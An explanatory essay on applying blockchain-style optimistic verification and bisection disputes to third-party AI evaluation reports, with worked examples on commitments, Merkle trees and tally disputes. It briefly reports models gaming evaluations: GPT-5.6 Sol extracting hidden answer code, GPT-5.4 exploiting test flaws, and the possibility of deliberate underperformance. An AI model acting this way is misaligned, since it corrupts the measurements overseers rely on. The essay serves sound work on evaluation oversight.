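# Can AI evaluation reports be verified by accepting them unless a challenger proves them wrong?

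## What an outside evaluation report claims, and who might want to check it

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation other than the company that built it. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, records how it attempts them, scores the records and writes a report, usually with a conclusion about what the model can or cannot do. Developers cite these reports when they release a model. Regulators, customers and insurers may also rely on them, but most of these readers have no practical way to check whether a report is right.

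Computer scientists have partly solved a similar problem, in which someone with a weak computer pays a stranger with a powerful one to run a long computation and lacks the computing power to repeat it. One solution is to accept the stranger's result by default, give others a fixed period to dispute it, and narrow any dispute to a single step that the weak computer can check. This is called optimistic verification, and some blockchains depend on it. It is unclear whether it could also work for AI evaluation reports. Nobody appears to have published a full scheme, so an answer has to combine research on checking computations with research on testing AI models.

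### From tasks to a conclusion

A task is an instruction and whatever the model needs to carry it out. In a test of hacking skill, the instruction might be to find a known security flaw in a program, and the model might be given a sealed-off computer running that program.

A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator surrounds it with a harness. OpenAI's guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), uses the term for prompts, tools, memory, retries and the logic that controls them. The harness passes the instruction to the model, then executes each command the model writes and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. The transcript is the log of the whole exchange. A grader then decides whether the model solved the task. The grader may be a program that compares the submission with a stored answer, another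 AI model following marking instructions, or a person. If the model gets one attempt per task, graded pass or fail, the headline score is the share of tasks passed.

That score reflects the whole arrangement, not just the model. OpenAI notes that a model may fail a task in a simple harness but complete it in one that keeps track of earlier work and tries again after an error. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, and OpenAI advises evaluators to present a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

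### What each party knows and wants

The developer knows the most about the model because it has the training history, the unreleased versions and its own test results. It wants to release the model, have people believe its safety claims and keep its secrets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it keeps some information secret because it could help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. A developer also has a reason to check an outsider's work, since a mistaken finding of danger could delay a release.

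An evaluator knows its tasks, its transcripts and how hard it tried, but sees only as much of the developer's work as the developer allows. It wants to be right, but it also wants the developer to invite it back. The best documented case is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free tokens from them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, discloses that the evaluators' need for good working relationships affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. The evaluators sometimes held back an unflattering claim that they considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any company could also have silently left the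 pilot partway through. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers could not have guessed at these pressures from the rest of the report.

Regulators want findings they can act on, but many can't produce them on their own. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise and to match the private sector's pace. A regulator might be unable to repeat an evaluation even if it had the legal power to demand every transcript.

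The public has little beyond the published text, and some withholding is unavoidable. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government testing bodies, recommends transparency by default. But it also recommends withholding dangerous test material, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and a large part of any test set that could end up in the training data of later models. Trusted bodies and the developer may receive more. So evaluators often should not publish the tasks and transcripts, which a checker needs most.

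### Access and review in late 2026

Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A few, including government institutes in Britain and the United States, tested models before release. Evaluators typically worked under custom, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw.

A few evaluators have since gained more access and published some of their terms. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, using five tasks. It had ten business days of access through the API, which lets programs send requests to the model. Anthropic did not pay METR. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text in the system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a model. METR (2026) described the same arrangement for Claude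 Mythos 5.2 in November. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and supplemented these with its own tests. OpenAI had more control over the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing.

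In a newer arrangement, evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months within a defined scope. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks and a handful of models, OpenAI decides on any request for more, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)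 also contrasted the pilot with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

Deeper access also gives the developer more to redact. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that fact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. Evaluators can still disagree with a developer that holds these rights. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July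 models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In these engagements, the developer carries out the formal review before publication. Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. An outside reader who suspects that a score is wrong can't use this route. They could try to repeat the evaluation, but Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, warns that replication may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which is often difficult to get.

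### Fingerprints for evidence that stays private

An evaluator who cannot publish the evidence can use a hash function to prove later that nobody has altered it. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

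A commitment is a file's fingerprint, or hash, which someone publishes before handing over the file. If an evaluator publishes the hash of a transcript on Monday and hands over the transcript on Friday, the recipient can hash it and compare. An edit on Wednesday would make the hashes differ. If the file contained only "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched, so the evaluator adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeps the number secret until the handover.

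A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces the fingerprints of a large collection of files to one. The evaluator hashes each record to get its fingerprint, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. For example, four records might have the fingerprints 12, 45, 8 and 71, and a toy rule might combine two fingerprints by multiplying the left one by ten, adding the right one, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97.

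| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 12 | 45 | 8 | 71 |
| Combined in pairs | 68 | | 54 | |
| Root | 55 | | | |

The evaluator publishes only the 55. To prove later that record 3 was in the collection, it hands over that record plus the numbers 71 and 68. The checker hashes the record to get 8, combines 8 with 71 to get 54, then combines 68 with 54 to get 55, which matches the published number. A substitute record with the fingerprint 9 would have led to 65. Unlike a real hash function, this toy rule is easy to cheat. With 512 records, the tree has nine levels of combining, so a checker can verify one record with nine fingerprints, without seeing the other 511.

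None of this makes the evidence true. An evaluator could invent 512 transcripts and commit to them without difficulty.

### 217 out of 512

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 512 tasks, with a named harness and one attempt at each. The model solves 217 of them, or 42.4%, and the evaluator concludes that the model lacks a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. These numbers are invented, but real reports contain the same kind of reasoning. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tasks. Using other evidence as well, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

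Four things could be false in the invented report. The simplest is the tally. The grader's marks might add up to 207, or someone might have counted one task twice and left another out. Anyone who has the list of 512 marks can settle this quickly.

The list contains no information about the runs behind the marks. The evaluator claims that a specific version of the model, in a specific harness, produced every transcript on the first attempt. But it might have tested the wrong version, allowed second attempts on some tasks, or, at worst, made up the transcripts. Even an honest evaluator can be wrong about the version, because it cannot see which model is answering its API requests.

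Genuine transcripts can be graded incorrectly. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first count suggested that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to one task, and METR warned that its overall measurement depended heavily on how it treated such cases. If 30 of the 217 passes in the example came from such exploits, the score would drop to 36.5%. Graders can also reject a correct answer for not meeting a requirement that the task never stated.

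The report's conclusion can be false even if all the claims supporting it are sound. The AAIMES Network wants almost all evaluations to include a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar tasks. For a score of 217 out of 512, or 42.4%, that range is roughly 38% to 47%. The interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for a poor harness, a small budget or a model that deliberately underperforms. Arithmetic alone also can't establish that a model scoring 42.4% "lacks the capability".

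Readers can also mistake what a report concluded when someone else cites it. METR wrote that its work on Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model cited external testing as consistent with the company's own determination that the model was far from substituting for its research staff. The two statements are compatible, but a hurried reader could take the second as an endorsement that METR never gave. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the broader criticism that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

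The proposal would apply optimistic verification to a report like the one in the example. The evaluator, as the asserter, posts the report with a commitment to the evidence behind it. A regulator, a standards body or an automated program serves as the referee, and at first does nothing. A challenger then has a set time, called the challenge window, to allege a specific error. If one does, the two sides repeatedly split their disagreement, a process called bisection, until the referee has one small piece to judge. If no challenger proves an error, the report stands.

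## How a weak referee settles a dispute about a long computation

Computer scientists began studying such disputes well before blockchains existed. They wanted to know what someone with little computing power could learn from powerful parties who might lie. Two parties who contradict each other are easier to check than a single party, because each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

### From rival experts to rented computers

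Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced the refereed game, in which two rivals argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question before a referee, who questions each of them in private. The rivals have unlimited computing power, while the referee has little. The model assumes that whichever rival is right also follows the rules.

Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit the main results on what such a referee can settle to Feige and Kilian (1997), in *Making Games Short (Extended Abstract)*. With one round of questions and answers, the referee can settle exactly the problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. If the number of rounds may grow with the length of the problem, the referee can settle every problem solvable in exponential time, which means that the running time may multiply with each letter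 added to the problem. Both results assume rivals with unlimited computing power, which no real challenger has.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, replaced the all-powerful rivals with cloud servers. In their method, called refereed delegation, a customer gives the same computation to several servers and is guaranteed to find the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. The method works for any program the servers can run in a reasonable time, and the only cryptography it needs is a hash function. The researchers built a prototype called Quin for Windows programs and tested it on live cloud servers. In their journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), they describe the method for a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and note that it can be adapted to other models.

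Blockchain developers later arrived at the same idea. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, designed a system called TrueBit for Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. They credit Canetti and colleagues with the essential idea and say they rediscovered it independently. Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrum*, built a system of the same name around optimistic verification.

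### Finding one wrong step

A running program moves through a sequence of states. A state is everything the machine holds at one moment, including the contents of its memory and its place in the program. The full sequence is called the execution trace.

A referee gives two workers, Ada and Ben, a program that starts with the number 7 and repeats one step eight times: multiply by 3, add 2, and keep the last two digits. Ada reports 87. Ben makes a mistake in the sixth step and reports 5.

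| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 7 | 23 | 71 | 15 | 47 | 43 | 31 | 95 | 87 |
| Ben | 7 | 23 | 71 | 15 | 47 | 43 | 33 | 1 | 5 |

The referee has not seen this table and knows only that the workers started from the same number and ended with different ones. It asks both for their number after step 4, and both say 47, so the error must come later. For step 6, Ada reports 31 and Ben reports 33, so the error is in step 5 or step 6. Both report 43 after step 5, so the error is in step 6. The referee multiplies 43 by 3, adds 2, keeps the last two digits and gets 31. Ben loses, and the referee accepts Ada's 87 after doing only one of the eight steps itself.

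In a real computation the state may fill gigabytes, so the workers send fingerprints of their states instead. Before the questions start, each worker also builds a Merkle tree over its fingerprints and sends the referee the root, which commits the worker to its whole trace and prevents it from altering the trace during the dispute.

The referee can search these trees from the top down. It asks each worker for the two fingerprints directly below the root, which cover the left and right halves of the trace. If the left fingerprints differ, it continues on the left. If they match, the left halves are identical, so it continues on the right. Repeating this step always leads to the first disagreement. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) uses this form of the search.

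At the end the referee holds a fingerprint of the last state the workers agree on and two conflicting fingerprints for the next one. It doesn't need the whole memory to decide between them. If the disputed instruction adds two numbers, a worker hands over those numbers and the few fingerprints that connect them to the agreed fingerprint. The referee checks that the numbers belong to the agreed state, adds them, and computes the correct next fingerprint. Kalodner and colleagues designed Arbitrum's virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, so that this final check takes a small, fixed amount of work regardless of the program's size.

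### Why an honest worker cannot lose

Suppose Ada is honest and Ben claims a different result. The referee begins with point *a* at the starting state, where the workers agree, and point *b* at the result, where they disagree. It can on its own check the starting state. In *Outsourcing Computation* (2019), for instance, the first row of the trace encodes the program's input.

In each round the referee picks a point *m* between *a* and *b*. If the workers agree at *m*, it becomes the new *a*, and if they disagree, it becomes the new *b*. Either way, they still agree at *a* and disagree at *b*, and the gap is smaller. Eventually *a* and *b* are one step apart.

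All of Ada's fingerprints are correct, so the one that she and Ben both gave at *a* is correct. From that state, the next instruction can lead to only one new state, and Ada's fingerprint at *b* is the fingerprint of that state. Ben gave a different one at *b*, so when the referee executes the instruction, the result matches Ada's fingerprint and not Ben's.

This works however Ben lies, even if he makes a thousand errors, invents each answer when asked, or returns to the true trace for a while and then leaves it again. A referee that asks only about midpoints might then miss the earliest disagreement, but it would still find a step where the two workers go from agreeing to disagreeing, which is enough to catch him.

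Ben could cheat if he found two different states with the same fingerprint. He could then agree with Ada about the fingerprint and show the referee a false state that matches it. A good hash function makes this impossible in practice, but Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that for any fixed fingerprint length, accidental matches become likely once a computation is large enough, so very large computations need longer fingerprints.

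The proof protects an honest worker, but it protects the referee only if at least one worker is honest. If Ada and Ben give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute. If they give different wrong answers, one of those answers may still win. Hiring more workers makes it more likely that at least one is honest. The referee can set them against each other in pairs and dismiss each loser, and an honest worker will survive every round.

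### A trillion steps in ten rounds

A processor that executes a billion steps per second finishes a computation of 2^40 steps (about 1.1 trillion) in about 18 minutes, but a referee who checked one step per second would need almost 35,000 years. Halving the disputed stretch 40 times reduces it to a single step, so a dispute takes 40 rounds. If the computation were twice as long, the dispute would take 41.

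TrueBit can use fewer rounds by cutting the disputed stretch into more pieces. In each round, the party defending the result posts *c* fingerprints from evenly spaced points, and the challenger identifies the first one that differs from its own. The next round covers only the piece that ends at that point. A computation of *t* steps therefore needs log *t* / log *c* rounds. With sixteen pieces, each round narrows the dispute as much as four halvings would, so 2^40 steps need 10 rounds.

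Sixteen-way splits shorten the dispute, but the defending party has to post 160 fingerprints in total, compared with 80 for two-way splits. The choice hardly matters for computers that reply in seconds. But if the parties were organisations that each took a day to reply, the two-way dispute would last 80 days and the sixteen-way dispute 20.

The total amount of data stays small. Teutsch and Reitwießner calculate the number of bits that the parties post as

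(log *t* / log *c*) · (*cσ* + log *c*) + 2 · ((2*σ* + 1) · log *s* + 5 + *p*)

where *σ* is the length of a fingerprint, *s* is the size of the memory and *p* is the space needed to record the machine's internal state. The part before the plus sign between the two products covers the search, and the rest covers the final step. For 2^40 steps, sixteen-way splits, 256-bit fingerprints and a gigabyte of memory, the sum is a little over nine kilobytes, ignoring the small term *p*.

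The parties have much more to do than the referee, because each has to run the whole computation and be able to produce the fingerprint of any state on request. Teutsch and Reitwießner warn that this overhead can make a dispute impractical even when the computation itself is feasible. They add that challengers may lose interest in a dispute that would outlast a human life.

The structure of some computations shortens the dispute. TrueBit's example is multiplying two large tables of numbers, where each entry in the answer is a sum of many products. The challenger names one wrong entry and posts the running totals that lead to a different value. The defender must then point to a running total that doesn't follow from the one before it, and the referee checks one multiplication and one addition. The tally in the invented evaluation report is also a running total. A dispute over whether its 512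 marks add up to 217 or 207 would take nine halvings, which is slower than adding up the marks.

Theorists have also designed protocols that need very few rounds. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) uses heavier cryptography to reduce the exchange to a single round. Kol and Raz studied the trade-off between rounds and communication for computations laid out as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations. If the longest chain of operations has length *d*, the communication needed for a dispute of *r* rounds grows roughly as the *r*th root of *d*. Ignoring smaller factors, a chain of a million operations needs a million units of communication with one round, a thousand with two and a hundred with three.

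### Accepting a result unless someone objects

Refereed delegation requires paying at least two workers for every computation, even if they always agree, while optimistic verification requires paying only one. In Arbitrum, an asserter posts a result and a bond, which is money it loses if the result proves false. If nobody objects during the challenge window, the system accepts the result and returns the bond.

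A challenger must also post a bond. The asserter then splits its claim in two. The first part is that the first half of the steps leads from the starting state to a certain middle state, and the second is that the remaining steps lead from there to the result. The challenger picks the half it disputes, and the asserter splits that half in the same way, until only one step is left. The asserter must then supply the values that the step's instruction used, which the referee can check. Either party loses at once if it misses a deadline. The winner recovers its own bond and takes half of the loser's, and the referee keeps the other half.

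The correctness argument is even shorter in this version. If the original claim is false, at least one of its halves must be false, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. An honest challenger who has run the computation can therefore pick a false half each round until the asserter is left with a false claim about one step, which it cannot prove. If the original claim is true, an honest asserter can split it into two true halves each round, so whichever halves the challenger picks, the asserter ends up with a true claim about one step and proves it.

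Some optimistic systems skip the splitting. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the simplest kind, in which a challenge makes the blockchain perform the whole computation. This requires a referee strong enough to do all the work, a requirement the splitting was meant to avoid.

A dishonest challenger can also try to lose. Suppose an asserter posts a false result and a friend challenges it, then deliberately loses. If the result then became final, no one else could challenge it. Kalodner and colleagues prevent this by never letting a challenged result become final, even if the asserter wins. The asserter has to post it again, which opens a new period for challenges. An evaluation report that had survived one challenge would deserve similar caution, since its challenger might have been incompetent or friendly to the asserter.

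When nobody challenges a result, several capable parties may have repeated the computation and got the same answer, or nobody may have checked. In Arbitrum's original design, each program has a list of managers who may challenge claims about it, and one honest manager is enough to stop a false result. Kalodner and colleagues advise people to rely on a program only if they trust at least one of its managers, and suggest that users could serve as managers themselves. Teutsch and Reitwießner don't think it's realistic to expect someone to check results faithfully without pay in a large public system, so TrueBit pays its checkers.

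The procedure doesn't require a cryptocurrency. Kalodner and colleagues allow a single central body to act as the referee, and a regulator could take that role if it could enforce the deadlines and penalties. The referee sees only fingerprints and the details of one step, so most of the computation stays private from it. That would appeal to an evaluator with dangerous test material, but the challenger still needs the full data to find an error, so the evaluator would have to share that material with the challenger.

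### Five assumptions behind the guarantee

The proofs above depend on conditions that a computer program can meet more easily than an evaluation report can:

1. **A fully specified, deterministic program.** The parties must agree in advance on the program, its input and the meaning of every instruction, and the same state must always lead to the same next state. Otherwise two honest parties could get different results, and the search would lead to a disagreement in which neither had made an error.
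2. **Data that the challenger can read.** A challenger needs the program, the input and anything else that the computation uses, and a commitment reveals none of these.
3. **At least one honest and able challenger.** Someone has to repeat the computation, notice the error, post a bond and see the dispute through. An honest party without the necessary computers is no help.
4. **Rounds that end in time.** Each party needs long enough to compute its answer and deliver it, and must lose if it stays silent. Arbitrum limits the number of steps in one claim so that challengers can repeat them before the window closes.
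5. **A final step that the referee can judge.** The smallest piece of the dispute must have a definite right answer that the referee can find on its own.

Running an AI model on a task is a computation, and two recent systems, Verde and TAO, apply this kind of search to neural networks. Judging the model's abilities from its answers is a different problem. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies how a weak checker can establish properties of a model it can only query, with help from two competing parties, one of whom is honest. The researchers conclude that known protocols for refereed delegation do not appear to apply directly in that setting, so they designed new ones. They believe theirs is the first work to use two competing parties for this purpose.

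### Disputes on blockchains in 2026

Optimistic verification is in daily use on rollups, which are blockchains that process transactions on their own computers and post the results to a larger blockchain, usually Ethereum. Ethereum is a good example of a weak referee because thousands of computers repeat every step it executes, which makes each step expensive and long computations impractical.

The rollup Arbitrum One uses this procedure when someone moves money back to Ethereum. According to Arbitrum's documentation, a validator posts a claim covering the withdrawal about an hour after the request reaches Ethereum. Anyone may dispute the claim during the next seven days, after which the money becomes available. This is more open than the 2018 design, which had a fixed list of managers. Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)* reports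 that Arbitrum, Optimism and Cartesi all repeatedly split a dispute until a single step remains, while a project called Fuel settles disputes in one round.

Teixeira and a co-author explain in *Best of Both Worlds?* that the week-long window protects against an attacker who temporarily stops a challenger's messages from reaching Ethereum. If the window were a few hours, an attacker could post a false claim, block every objection until the window closed, and take the money. The window would need to be long even if a dispute took one message instead of many rounds.

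A reliable count of real disputes is hard to find, and the designers expected few. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought heavy penalties would lead participants to use the dispute procedure rarely, if at all. Kalodner and colleagues wrote that disputes should never occur if everyone follows their incentives. A lack of disputes could therefore mean that the bonds are deterring false claims, or that errors are getting through because nobody checks. It also leaves the procedure largely untested against determined opponents. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* analyzes three designs that let anyone take part, including Arbitrum's current BoLD protocol, and argues that all three are vulnerable in different ways.

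Several rollups are now moving to validity proofs. The party that posts a result attaches a cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly. The referee can check this proof quickly, so nobody has to repeat the computation or wait for objections. Blockchain developers usually call these zero-knowledge (ZK) proofs, after a related technique for hiding the data involved.

The main drawback is the cost of producing the proof. Teixeira and a co-author, who favour interactive disputes, estimate that producing one takes orders of magnitude more computing than running the program. For a rollup with modest traffic, they put the cost at $0.33 per block of transactions, or about $5.2 million a year at one block every two seconds. The estimate is rough, since the prices they collected for proving a single block ranged from a few cents to $22, depending on the blockchain and the proving system.

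Rollups are still moving to validity proofs despite those costs. In February, Optimism (2026) announced a partnership with the company Succinct to make validity proofs the standard on its widely used rollup software and eliminate the challenge period, starting with its own main network. In May 2026, Base, a rollup started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, replaced its interactive disputes with a combination of ZK proofs and proofs from trusted hardware, which uses chips that can certify which program they ran. The Defiant's *Base launches Azul upgrade, takes step toward Stage 2 decentralization* reported that withdrawals could take as little as one day when both kinds of proof agreed. In June, Base cut the waiting period from seven days to five for results with only one proof. Anyone can still use a ZK proof to dispute a bad result.

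Optimistic acceptance can also work without bisection. Succinct offers a version of its software that produces a ZK proof only when someone disputes a result, so one proof replaces the dozens of messages in a bisection. Celo, a blockchain designed for payments, announced in *Jello Hardfork Successfully Activates on Mainnet, Introducing OP Succinct Lite* that it was the first to run this version on a live network.

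An evaluator who could supply a validity proof would need neither a challenger nor a challenge window. But the proof would still require an exactly specified program, and producing it would multiply the already high cost of running the models. It would also show only that the program ran correctly, so it would not reveal a grader that marks good answers wrong.

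## Turning a report into a claim that can be challenged, and opening the evidence

"The model lacks a dangerous capability" is too vague for two sides to split into smaller and smaller pieces. "The model passed 217 of 512 tasks" is better, but it doesn't specify which version of the model, which tasks or which harness. An evaluator can commit to each of these, and has to make most of the commitments before anyone sees a result.

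### What to fix, and when

The list below is an inference from what disputes over ordinary programs require. It does not describe any evaluator's current practice.

| When | What the evaluator commits to | What a challenger could then prove |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | The model, as a fingerprint of its weights | The evaluator tested another version |
| | The task set, with answer keys and test files | Someone swapped or dropped a task |
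| | The harness, as exact code and prompts | Some runs used other prompts or tools |
| | The budget of tokens, time and attempts | A run got more or less than its share |
| | The grader and the averaging rule | The score follows a different rule |
| Just before each run | A numbered log entry with the run's seed | A run is missing |
| After each run | The transcript | Someone edited the transcript |
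| After grading | The mark for each transcript | The marks do not add up to the score |

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so reusing the seed repeats those choices.

An evaluator that works through an API can't fingerprint the weights, because it doesn't have them. The developer would have to publish the fingerprint and sign each response as coming from the model with that fingerprint. The signature prevents the developer from later denying that it made this statement, though the statement could still be false.

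Names and version numbers identify evaluation tasks less reliably than fingerprints do. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for evaluation results and a public repository that held more than 200,000 of them by May 2026. To test the format, the researchers re-ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a widely used harness, and compared the scores with the official ones task by task. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but had no tasks in common, which the researchers traced to a change in how the data-processing software ordered its rows. On another, one model's official answers were blank and scored zero, while the re-run produced text. Fingerprints of the tasks would have exposed the first mismatch before anyone compared scores, and the second shows why the transcripts need to be on record too.

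The averaging rule can change the score substantially. Suppose 400 of the 512 tasks are easy and 112 are hard, and the model passes 207 easy ones and 10 hard ones. Pooling all the tasks gives 42.4%, while averaging the pass rates of the two groups gives 30.3%. If 12 of the failed runs were crashes and the evaluator leaves them out, the pooled score becomes 43.4%. All three figures come from the same task results, so a challenger can call one of them wrong only if the evaluator has already stated the rule.

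### Runs that nobody mentions

Suppose the evaluator runs all 512 tasks three times, keeps the set with the lowest score, and only then builds a Merkle tree over those transcripts. Every transcript is genuine and matches its fingerprint, and the tree contains no trace of the other 1,024 runs, so a challenger could check all of it without finding an error. A commitment prevents the evaluator from changing the transcripts later, but a challenger can't use it to detect runs that were left out.

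To catch omitted runs, someone has to record each run before it produces a result. The evaluator could send a numbered entry to a log kept by another organisation, then start the run. When the report comes out, every entry in the log needs either a transcript or an explanation for why there isn't one, such as a crash. If run 318 has neither, the referee can rule against the evaluator without knowing what happened in that run.

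The evaluator could still start runs without logging them, so a second record outside its control would help. A developer's API logs, for example, would show about three times as many requests as 512 runs should need. But the developer would have to check them and want to complain. An evaluator that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers leaves no such record.

An evaluator that chooses its own seeds can try different sets in private until one gives the score it wants, then register that set. The referee can prevent this by issuing the seeds after the evaluator has committed to everything else. An evaluator might also register four plans with different harnesses and reveal only one, so the log should show how many plans each evaluator has registered, even if their contents stay secret.

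Honest evaluators also have to change their plans when tasks turn out to be broken or graders miss cheating, as METR's graders did with GPT-5.4. Under Batzner and colleagues' sensible rule for corrections, an accepted record never changes, and anyone correcting it adds a new record linked to the old one. Their format is weaker on timing. It requires the record's creation time but makes the time of the evaluation optional, and neither shows that the evaluator settled the method before seeing the results.

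### Nine rounds to one task

Once the marks are committed, the two sides can dispute the tally. The certifiable-sum protocol in *Refereed Learning* is a method for checking a long sum. Suppose the committed marks in the running example add up to 207, but the evaluator reports 217. The evaluator states a total for each half of the task list, and the referee checks that the two totals add up to 217. The challenger, who has seen the marks, names a half whose total is wrong. The evaluator then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats until, after nine rounds, a single task is left.

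| Round | Tasks in dispute | First half: claimed (true) | Second half: claimed (true) | Challenger names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | 113 (103) | 104 (104) | First |
| 2 | 1–256 | 52 (52) | 61 (51) | Second |
| 3 | 129–256 | 33 (27) | 28 (24) | First |
| 4 | 129–192 | 17 (17) | 16 (10) | Second |
| 5 | 161–192 | 9 (5) | 7 (5) | First |
| 6 | 161–176 | 4 (4) | 5 (1) | Second |
| 7 | 169–176 | 3 (1) | 2 (0) | First |
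| 8 | 169–172 | 1 (1) | 2 (0) | Second |
| 9 | 171–172 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | First |

The evaluator is left claiming that the model passed task 171. It has to open the committed mark for that task, along with the nine fingerprints that connect the mark to the root of the tree. The mark is a fail, so the evaluator loses. The referee has looked at one of the 512 marks.

The evaluator can't avoid this by moving the ten extra passes around, because a false total always has at least one false half, as a false claim does in Arbitrum. In rounds 3, 5, 7 and 9 both halves are false, and the challenger could have named either.

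The referee now knows that 217 is wrong, but not by how much. In an ordinary computation, the size of the error hardly matters, since one wrong step is enough to discredit the result. In an evaluation, one wrong mark changes the score by only 0.2 percentage points, while thirty could change the conclusion. The full protocol therefore includes a second run with the roles reversed, in which the challenger claims 207 and the evaluator tries to find a false half. If at least one of them is honest, the total that isn't disproved is correct, and the referee has checked only two marks.

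The protocol is most useful when the marks are secret or take a lot of work to check, because otherwise the referee could add them up. For example, the challenger might accept the addition but argue that a proper reading of the transcripts gives 187 passes. The same nine rounds would then leave the referee one transcript to grade. A challenger who has read the transcripts could skip the rounds and point to one bad mark, but that would prove an error of only one pass, not thirty.

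### When both sides agree on the facts

Two reports can disagree without either being false. Batzner and colleagues recall that LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The two evaluators had used different harnesses, so both scores can be correct, and the repository would accept both as valid records.

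The researchers also work through a harder case, which is hypothetical because nobody had yet disputed a contribution when they wrote. A contributor copies results for an AI agent from a public leaderboard. The agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated version of the harness, and that the current version gives lower scores. Another contributor replies that the entry should stay as the authoritative public record from that time. Both sides agree on which model, harness and settings produced the result, and disagree only on which harness version should count. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, and invite the developers to submit a new one, but they would not rule on which run is correct.

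Bisection could not settle this either, because each harness version is a separate program and each side may have run its own correctly. A referee can decide whether version 2 gave 217 passes, but the choice of version 2 has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator's rules or an agreement between the evaluator and the developer. They would do better to choose before the runs, when neither knows which version will favour it.

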